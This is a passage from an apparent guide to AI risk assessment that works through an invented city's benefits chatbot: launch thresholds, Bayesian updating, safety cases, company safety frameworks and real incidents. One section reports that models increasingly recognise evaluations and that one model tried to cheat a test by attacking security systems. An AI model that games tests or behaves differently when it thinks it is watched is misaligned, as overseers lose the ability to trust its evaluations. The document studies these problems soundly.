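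People can also act before analysts finish studying the uncertainty. EFSA (2018) tells its staff to start at a level of detail that suits the assessment and refine it only as far as needed, or as time allows. Every EFSA panel and unit tried the draft guidance on at least one assessment during a one-year trial, and EFSA then made the approach compulsory. This suggests that a busy organisation can work this way, although EFSA has many more scientists than a benefits office.

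Stating uncertainty may reduce public trust less than officials sometimes fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments covered facts such as unemployment figures, so residents might react differently to a range for how many of them a chatbot will harm.

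Readers are often right to suspect that caveats protect the writer. Nobody can show that "some residents may be misled" was wrong. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and a provisional value with a range and a date is much easier to prove wrong. If the city's test finds an error rate of 12%, everyone will see that the range of 0.5% to 8% was too narrow.

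An author can still avoid committing to an answer by giving a range wide enough to include anything. Under EFSA's approach, an assessor who won't exclude any possibility has to report the question as inconclusive, which makes the consequence of such a range visible. Benford and colleagues also make assessors responsible for analysing the uncertainty and decision-makers responsible for deciding what to do about it. In the invented city, the analyst is still to blame for a careless 2% even if it comes with a caveat, and the council can't claim it wasn't warned once it has read that "nobody has measured the error rate on our own rules".

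## Deciding on launch and revising as results arrive

The council of the invented city now has an estimate, a range and a list of things nobody has measured. That is enough to make a decision, because the council can launch the benefits assistant or give it up, but it can also wait for a particular test or start with a small group of residents and watch closely.

| Decision | When it fits | The benefits assistant (invented) |
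|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A plausible harm would be severe and beyond repair, and no safeguard or smaller version removes it | A version that can look up claimants' addresses gives one to a user posing as a relative |
| Delay for a named test | A result due soon could change the decision | The error rate on the city's own rules, due in four weeks |
| Launch to a limited group | The open questions are about real use, and staff can find and repair the harm | 2,000 conversations with English-speaking residents over three months |
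| Launch fully, with monitoring | Even the pessimistic end of the range is tolerable | All English speakers, with caseworkers rereading every "you don't qualify" conversation |

A city can refuse a risk without knowing its precise probability. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit some risks outright instead of managing them. A city will rarely face a danger that large, but it can also rule out the risk of a reply that helps a violent man find his former partner.

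Delaying the launch can also harm residents. On the city's invented figures, residents lose 364 claims a year under the plan with interpreters and 628 with no assistant, so each month of delay means about 22 more lost claims. The council should delay only for a test that has a date and at least one possible result that would change its decision, not for a general need for more evaluation.

### Setting the rule before seeing the result

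The city plans to test the assistant on 1,000 questions, and the council will meet when caseworkers have marked the first 300 answers. Before the test starts, it adopts this rule (invented):

| Harmful errors in 300 answers | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | Launch to all English speakers, with monitoring |
| 1 to 6 | Launch to the limited group while the test continues |
| 7 to 15 | Delay, correct the causes and test again with new questions |
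| 16 or more | Refuse this version |

Whatever the result, interpreters keep handling the other languages until the assistant passes a separate test in them.

People who have worked on a project for a year will find reasons to launch it. If the test finds seven errors, someone will argue that one of the questions was badly worded, which brings the count down to six. The argument may be correct, but nobody would have looked so hard at the wording if the count had been five. The city therefore also defines in advance what counts as an error, and the caseworkers who mark the answers don't see the running total.

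Repeating the test until it gives a good result is a subtler way to evade the rule. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% has about a 20% chance of making six errors or fewer in 300 answers. If the city ran five such tests and counted only the best, that chance would rise to about 68%.

The council can also check whether the rule is sensible. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% has less than a 1% chance of reaching the limited launch, which is reassuring. But an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of making no errors, so most systems this good would still have to start with the limited group. If the council finds that too strict, it should say so before the test.

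A rule may still turn out to be wrong, so somebody has to be able to change it. It is safest to make rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. In the invented city, the manager on duty can pause the assistant at once. Only the council can relax a threshold, and it must do so in public and record what the old rule would have required. The project manager, who has promised a launch date, can propose a change but not approve it.

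### Thresholds and staged release at AI companies

The largest AI developers publish rules of this kind for catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Murray and colleagues point out that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much harm is likely. US aviation regulators do set a threshold for risk. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

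Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds as an early warning, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

A capability threshold delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack capabilities, and slowed the model's development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI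 had strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient for release.

OpenAI staged the release by user and by capability. Selected organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident in the model's calibration. Restricting the cyber capabilities probably does more for safety, because that restriction can last as long as necessary, while a few days with early customers will reveal only common faults.

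OpenAI has also changed its risk thresholds. It once said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company decided it could release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold. The delay is evidence that the threshold had some effect. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the safeguards met it, and was revising it at the time. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does include a process for approving changes.

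Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific than Google DeepMind's framework about who decides. Version 3.4 was still current in early December, according to Anthropic.

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust too, if the case depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose |
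| What prompts a new analysis | New capabilities that could undermine the earlier reasoning; incidents and other findings after release | A report every 3 to 6 months; public release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks, within 30 days |
| Who changes the rules | Corporate governance bodies review updates; the company reviews the framework at least yearly | The board, in consultation with the trust, with a public log of changes |

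Outside reviewers have similar complaints about Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's regular risk reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse. A council has a smaller version of this problem if it already knows it would override a threshold to meet a launch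 date, and it should set a threshold it can keep.

Companies can also hold models back more broadly. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on its builders' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

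### What the first 300 answers show

Every figure in this test is invented. Each of the 300 answers comes from a different conversation, and for now we assume they are representative. The council wants to know whether it could do without interpreters, so the calculation covers all 100,000 conversations a year. With reliance at 40% and uncorrected errors at 50%, each percentage point of error rate means that 200 people a year lose a benefit (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.50).

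Suppose first that caseworkers find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one answer is free of error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a true rate of 2%, such a clean result would happen only about once in 430 tests. At 1% it would happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would be even less likely at any rate above 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. A quick way to find this bound is to divide 3 by the number of answers. If the other two inputs are right, the council can then say that the assistant would probably cause no more than 200 people a year to lose a benefit, but it can't say that the assistant makes no mistakes.

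Now suppose that caseworkers find three errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, which again means 200 people, though this time 200 is the best estimate rather than the upper limit. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 40 to 580 people. If the true rate were 0.2%, the test would find three or more errors only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 2.9%, the test would find three or fewer about as rarely. The city's old guess of 2% is well inside the interval, so the test doesn't rule it out.

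The city had agreed that the full test would replace that guess, but caseworkers have marked less than a third of the answers. Until they finish, the analyst can combine the guess with the partial result. Jackson and colleagues describe this method, called Bayesian updating, as a way to refine risk estimates as tests and incidents supply new data. It takes three steps:

1. **Write the guess as a distribution.** The analyst uses Beta(2, 98), a curve that gives the guess the same weight as 100 earlier answers, 2 of them wrong. Its mean is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. This starting point is called the prior.
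2. **Add the new results.** Three wrong answers go on the first number and 297 others on the second, which gives Beta(5, 395).
3. **Take the new mean.** It is 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25%, which means 250 people a year.

The new estimate is 1.25%, because the guess of 2% counts as 100 answers and the test result of 1% counts as 300. The new 95% range is about 0.4% to 2.5%, or 80 to 510 people. This range covers only uncertainty about the error rate, because the figures for reliance and correction are still five people's guesses.

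The prior is worth checking because Beta(2, 98) gives only a 1 in 400 chance that the error rate exceeds 8%, while the city's pending-input record gave about 1 in 20. If the analyst halves the prior's weight by using Beta(1, 49), the mean after the test is 1.14%, or about 230 people. That wouldn't change any decision here, and the prior matters less as answers accumulate. If the error rate across all 1,000 answers were the same 1%, Beta(2, 98) would give a mean of 1.09%.

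Three errors lead to the limited launch under the council's rule. The extra caseworker is still worth hiring, since preventing half of 250 losses of $600 each saves residents $75,000, and the caseworker costs $60,000.

### When few of the answers are in other languages

The city took its test questions from old phone enquiries, and 9% of callers ask for an interpreter, so only 27 of the 300 answers were in languages other than English. The planned share of 15% would require 45. If all three errors were among those 27, the error rate in other languages would be about 11%, with no errors in the 273 English answers, although the overall rate was 1%.

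The city would learn almost as little from a result with no errors. Even with no errors in 27 answers, the true error rate in other languages could be as high as 10.5%. At that rate, about 470 people would lose a benefit over the 15,000 conversations if 75% of errors went uncorrected, as the city assumed for these residents. With interpreters, the expected loss was 24 claims. The city would need 300 error-free answers in other languages to bring the upper bound down to 1%, and even then a good result in Spanish could hide a bad one in Vietnamese.

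### Why test results may not carry over to use

Garcia-Lorite and Merino stress that such measurements hold only for the model, prompt and configuration tested. If the benefits office rewrites the assistant's instructions after the test, it launches an untested system.

The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data included material from this test, so it built a new one from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A city runs the same risk if it tests its assistant on the frequently asked questions from its own website.

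Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues found, and some may behave differently when they do. Models also exploit loopholes in tests more often. OpenAI gave two models very difficult tasks and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none. This is a large improvement if Astra believed the situation was real, but a model that recognised the trap could have produced the same score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

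For the benefits assistant, the way residents write is probably a bigger source of error than the model recognizing that it is being tested. The limited launch lets the city check for both. Caseworkers can grade real conversations by the same rules as the test answers and compare the error rates. They can also send test questions through the public chat window one at a time, spelling mistakes included, so that little identifies them as a test. If the error rate is higher in real conversations, the city should use that rate instead of the test rate.

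### Arguing that the launch is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries is difficult.

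The argument starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The city's main claim might be that the limited launch will cost no more than 10 residents a benefit. It depends on four others (all invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers the main ways to lose a benefit | 30 of 40 old cases fit a known pathway | A quarter of the cases don't fit |
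| At most 2.5% of conversations contain a harmful error | 3 errors in 300 answers, combined with the earlier guess | Few answers in other languages, which is why the launch leaves them out |
| At most 1 in 5 of those errors costs someone a benefit | The panel's estimates of reliance and correction | Nobody has observed residents |
| The test resembles real use | Questions copied from phone calls | People may type differently from how they speak |

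The risk estimate connects the claims to the limit, since 2,000 conversations × 2.5% × 1 in 5 gives 10 people. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence that an organisation has identified and estimated the key hazards. The estimate alone isn't a safety case, because it can't show that the list of pathways is complete or that the test was realistic.

Confidence falls quickly when several claims must all hold. If the city is 95% sure of each of the four claims and they are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all of them hold. To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be almost 99% sure of each. Murray and colleagues report this as a known difficulty with quantifying safety cases, along with the doubtful assumption that the claims are independent.

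Anthropic's August 2026 report has a similar structure, with eight numbered claims supporting its assessment of the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One claim, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, corresponds to the first row of the city's table. Another is that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This claim draws on four weaker findings, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. For example, if the model could recognise when it was being tested, that could weaken more than one of the findings.

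### The objection that limited launches experiment on the public

A city runs a limited launch partly to learn from what happens to people. Residents who ask about help with the rent haven't volunteered for a study, and they can't take their claim to another city. At an error rate of 1.25%, the 2,000 conversations would include about 25 harmful answers, and about 5 residents would lose a benefit (invented figures). The city may not need residents' consent or an ethics committee's approval to launch a chatbot, although a medical trial with known risks to its participants would normally need both.

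Small launches can get less scrutiny than large ones. The US memorandum for federal agencies exempts some pilot projects from its full set of practices. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

Defenders of limited launches reply that every system has first users. If the city launched to everyone at once, the same three months would bring 25,000 conversations and about 60 lost benefits, with far less staff time for each conversation. Keeping only the phone line would leave residents with the clerks' mistakes and nobody to ask outside office hours. These are good reasons to prefer a small launch to a large one, but they don't justify using these particular residents without asking them. The city could easily fix this by showing a notice before the first question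 that explains the trial and offers the phone number instead.

Asking isn't enough by itself, because someone about to lose their home may agree to anything that promises a quick answer. The city should also meet these conditions:

- **A real alternative.** The phone line keeps its hours, and declining the trial doesn't slow anyone's claim.
- **Repair.** The city accepts late claims from anyone the assistant misinformed, and the assistant passes anyone who mentions violence or eviction to a person.
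- **Active checking.** Caseworkers reread all 2,000 conversations, about 150 a week, instead of waiting for complaints.
- **A useful size.** Six errors in 500 conversations would leave a range of 0.4% to 2.6%, hardly better than the one the city already has. With 25 in 2,000, the range would be 0.8% to 1.8%. A launch too small to teach anything exposes people for nothing.
- **A stopping rule.** Seven harmful answers in the first 200 conversations pause the trial. At the expected error rate this would be a false alarm about 1% of the time, and at a rate of 5% it would catch the problem about seven times in eight.

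Some of these conditions make the results less informative. As with the interviews, the residents who agree to take part won't be typical. If caseworkers phone everyone who got a wrong answer, as they should, the city won't find out how many of them would have lost a benefit without the call. It can only ask whether they had been planning to apply.

The city could also begin with people who are better able to protect themselves, such as advisers at the local charities. OpenAI similarly gave Astra's full cyber capabilities first to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Experts can give informed consent and will notice many faults, but they can't consent for the people their mistakes might hurt, and testing with them won't show how a worried resident reads an answer. Eventually the city has to let residents use the assistant. Doing so under the conditions above largely answers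 the objection, but the objection stands if the city offers no alternative and no repair.

### What should reopen the analysis

A launch decision applies to the system, users and evidence that the council considered. The city lists in advance the changes that would send the decision back (all entries invented):

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider updates the model | Rerun 50 fixed questions before residents use it; repeat the full test if the answers shift |
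| New tool | The assistant can submit claims | Describe the deployment again, trace new pathways and test before launch |
| New user group | Spanish speakers, or landlords asking about tenants | Estimate a separate error rate and add the group to the analysis |
| Incident | An eviction after a wrong answer | Pause, find the cause and look for others who got the same answer |
| Overdue input | The remaining 700 test answers are two weeks late | The council decides again on the evidence it has |

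The first trigger needs a way to tell whether answers have shifted. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method of grouping replies by meaning provides one, called total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in each group's share. Suppose the city asks its 50 questions ten times each:

| Reply (invented) | Before the update | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may qualify" | 70% | 62% | 8 |
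| Refers the resident to a caseworker | 26% | 24% | 2 |
| "You don't qualify" | 4% | 14% | 10 |

The distance is (8 + 2 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points. That is a reason for caseworkers to read the "you don't qualify" replies before any resident does. The new replies aren't necessarily worse, since the old model may have been too generous.

Some changes come from outside the system, such as the new income limits each January. A review on a fixed date catches these changes. Anthropic likewise combines regular reports with extra ones for particular events.

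An overdue result is the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing visible happens on the day it was due. The limited launch could continue for a year, with more residents joining each month and the 700 answers still unmarked. The city can prevent this by setting an end date for the trial, after which the assistant switches off unless the council votes to continue.

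## How well advance analyses have performed

When the invented city's trial ends, the council can compare the harm its analyst predicted with the harm its caseworkers found. Insurers similarly check their flood models against flood records. AI risk analyses seldom get such a test. Participants in the 2026 workshop described by Jackson and colleagues considered validation (checking whether a model's predictions are right) one of the least developed parts of the field.

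### Why it is hard to tell whether an analysis was right

Estimates of rare harms are hard to check because the harms seldom occur. The city put the chance of a faulty update at 1 in 1,000 in any month (an invented figure). If that is right, the chance of a year without one is 98.8%. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the chance is still 88.6%, so the council can learn very little from a quiet year about which figure is correct.

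Common harms leave more evidence, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures, that figures for the same kind of damage differ greatly between sources, and that it is often unclear whether an AI system or a person caused an incident. A family that never claimed a benefit may not appear in any record, whether the reason was a chatbot, a neighbour or a lost letter.

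A useful analysis also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose the city predicts 400 lost claims, hires the extra caseworker because of that prediction, and then counts 200. A critic could say that the analyst overestimated the risk by a factor of two. To prepare for this, the analyst can write down one prediction with the caseworker and one without, and also predict something the caseworker can't affect. For example, at an error rate of 2%, the assistant can be expected to give harmful answers in about 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, regardless of how many someone later corrects.

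Models of catastrophic risk are even harder to validate, because the evidence would have to come from the events they are meant to prevent. The workshop didn't resolve this. Jackson and colleagues settle for the more modest aim of giving decision-makers enough information to choose sensibly, and they discuss several partial checks.

### Backtesting, partial validation and stability

Backtesting means applying a method to past events whose outcomes are known. The invented city could ask an analyst who has never seen the phone line's error records to estimate how many claims the line lost, using the same three steps as for the assistant. If the analyst estimates 20 to 150 per 100,000 calls and the recorded figure is 40, the method has passed one test. A single pass is weak evidence, since anyone can pass by giving a wide enough range, so the city should repeat the exercise on other old services,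 such as its paper forms.

Backtesting will probably get harder. Jackson and colleagues expect records of activity without AI to become scarce as people use AI without recording it. In a few years, for example, some of the phone clerks' mistakes may also come from a chatbot.

Partial validation tests one component of the analysis. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "uplift studies", in which researchers measure how much better novices do at a hacking challenge when they have unrestricted access to a model. An analyst can compare the measured gain with the gain experts predicted before adding the measurement to the risk model. The comparison comes first because an estimate that already includes the measurement can't be tested against it.

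The city's limited launch is a partial validation of this kind. The analyst predicted about 25 harmful answers in 2,000 conversations, with a range of about 8 to 50. Suppose caseworkers find 31 (all these figures are invented). That is within the range, so it supports the estimate for the first step. But the caseworkers phone everyone who got a wrong answer, so the city still can't check its estimates for reliance and correction, or the estimate of lost claims based on them.

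The third check is to vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions stay the same, which requires no outcomes. One tool is the Shapley value, which measures an input's contribution to the result by averaging over every order in which the analyst could add the inputs. In the invented city, the error rate accounted for 81% of the uncertainty. The analyst can repeat the calculation five times, each time using one panel member's ranges. If the error rate accounts for the most uncertainty every time, the decision to measure it first doesn't depend on whom the city invited to the panel.

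Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, and that ranking is often enough to make a decision. A stable answer can still be wrong, for example if five panellists all forgot that residents share screenshots with their neighbours.

### Whether assessors agree

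If two competent teams rate the same risk differently, at least one of them is wrong. In the evaluation of *Farsight*, a scenario tool, raters sometimes differed widely on how likely a harm was. Curators of the AI Incident Database sometimes differed just as they did, but on how severe a past harm had been. A full analysis contains dozens of such ratings, which leaves more room for disagreement.

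A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two analysts at the invented benefits office independently sort 40 risks into "act" and "don't act". Each marks 10 for action, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. Two people marking 10 risks each at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts that:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

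A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The analysts disagreed about 8 of the 14 risks that either wanted to act on, and those 8 are the ones to discuss.

The Digital Services Act provides another kind of second opinion through yearly outside audits of the largest platforms. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the risk reports and audits measure companies against the law's list of systemic risks and don't establish whether users are safe. Even when an auditor is right, the company may not change what it does. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

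### Grok on X

X has built the chatbot Grok into its social network in various ways since 2024, as the technology law society SCL explains in *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can generate text and images with it.

NIST had already listed abusive sexual imagery among the risks of generative AI in 2024, and X had called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in one of its own risk reports. In the same report, X judged that it had the problem under control and classified the spread of such material as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None of the three annual reports that Vergnolle discusses assessed Grok. Their sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling minors' access, which does not protect a child whose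 photograph an adult has uploaded.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people at users' request, producing images of children undressed and in sexualised poses. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

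The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The proceedings also cover whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before deploying functions with a critical impact on those risks.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, so there is no official finding that X broke the law. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the report treats this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere.

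Vergnolle concludes that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and therefore belonged in the reports. This is one scholar's argument, summarised in an opinion piece ahead of the full study, and the Commission may disagree. Whatever the law requires, an analysis that leaves out an image generator cannot show its risks. The invented city would make the same mistake if it assessed its benefits website but left the chatbot on it to the supplier.

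### New York City's business chatbot

The MyCity chatbot was a much smaller project, and anyone could have checked for its error. New York launched it in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). An early notice on the page warned that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content" (THE CITY, 2024), so the city knew of the hazard in general terms. The Markup doesn't report what, if anything, the city had assessed before launch.

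Besides the bad advice on tips and housing vouchers, the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage and told users that a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. City inspectors would probably have found some of these errors by asking it a few dozen test questions.

After journalists reported the errors in March 2024, the city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was wrong in some areas but argued that it had to be used in the real world to improve (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. It also told users not to treat the replies as legal advice and to check them against the linked pages. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University objected that the city was releasing "unproven" software without oversight (NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot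 was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

The mayor's argument has some merit, since some faults only show up in use. But the new warnings left business owners to check the chatbot's answers, when they had come to it because they didn't know the rules.

The chatbot stayed up for about 22 months after the first reports. After a member of his transition team read the journalists' work, the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it to save money. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, with a message that the "beta test has ended". The purpose of the test is unclear, since the decision to end it came from a search for savings.

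### Anthropic's report on faster AI research

Anthropic's risk reports cover its own models rather than one customer's deployment, but Anthropic also has to rate dangers in them that haven't materialised. One is that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage the consequences. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's threshold for this danger. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

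In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

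METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw both versions. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found that the Risk Report understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

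In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that the company had already crossed it.

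"Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true in August, but the central estimate was 1.97 with a wide range, which is almost no evidence about whether the true value was above or below 2. The public version told readers that the figure was below 2 but left out how close it was. A city council would be in the same position if it read "below the 1% limit" when the estimate was 0.98%.

Outsiders can't easily repeat METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people with full access could reasonably disagree about it.

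Still, this is the only one of the three cases in which an outside reviewer with access to confidential material published a disagreement within three months. The reviewer, METR, had already examined the same section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards (METR, 2026).

A less noticed correction in the August report concerned Anthropic's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. The discovery made the earlier rating look too favourable. Any analysis that relies on a safeguard should therefore name someone who regularly checks that it is switched on.

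### What past forecasts imply for ranges

Many provisional values are forecasts, and people have scored AI forecasts more often than AI risk analyses. The research group Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the results. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a set of security challenges, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. All three forecasts were too low, though the first was off by less than one percentage point.

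Forecasters' ranges were a bigger problem than their central guesses. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% confidence ranges on questions about AI's future. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

An analyst could correct for overconfidence by widening every range. If a panel's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide. The invented city's range for the error rate runs from a quarter of the best guess to four times the best guess. Making it 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale turns the factor of 4 into a factor of about 30, and the range becomes 0.07% to 59%. That is too wide to plan with, so spending $2,000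 on a test makes more sense than doing more arithmetic on guesses.

The direction of the errors in the 2025 survey is also useful to an analyst. The errors concern test scores, so they don't show that estimates of harm are too low. A better model may well give fewer wrong answers about income limits, but it may also be able to do something the city had assumed it couldn't, such as working out from a few details where a resident's former partner now lives. If a risk is low only because the model isn't capable enough, the city should set that entry to expire after a few months.

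The city can also score its own panel. Suppose it has written down ten 90% ranges before the trial, for traffic, error rates, phone calls and so on. About nine should contain the result. If six or fewer do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if each range had a 90% chance of containing the result and the errors were independent.

### Failing to foresee a harm and failing to act on it

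A better list of harms would have made little difference in New York, where the city had published a warning about the hazard that caused the trouble. The Commission's case against Meta is similar, though it concerns advertisements rather than a language model. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission alleges that Meta listed scam advertisements as a risk in its first four annual assessments and that the risk stayed largely unchanged. It also faults the assessments for, among other things, not properly examining AI-generated endorsements by public figures. Meta can still contest the findings.

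In other cases the analysis itself fell short. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a preliminary finding that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its video recommendations could draw people into long runs of harmful content. Emotional dependence on chatbots comes closer to a failure of foresight. Early lists of risks covered only parts of it, and Google added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its risk reports in 2026, after the lawsuits of 2025.

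| Case | Known beforehand? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Yes, as a general danger | The reports left Grok out |
| MyCity chatbot | Yes, in the city's own notice | The city kept it online for 22 months after the errors became public |
| Anthropic's August report | Yes, and the company measured it | The public version hid how close the estimate was to the threshold |
| Scam advertisements on Meta | Yes, in four reports | Weak safeguards and incomplete analysis (preliminary finding) |
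| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Only in part | Early lists and tests mostly missed it |

Most of these dangers were known, but five cases can't show that this is typical. Regulators and journalists find it easier to prove that a company ignored a listed danger than that it should have foreseen a new one. Successes also rarely become public, because a product that an organisation quietly dropped after a risk analysis found serious problems doesn't make the news.

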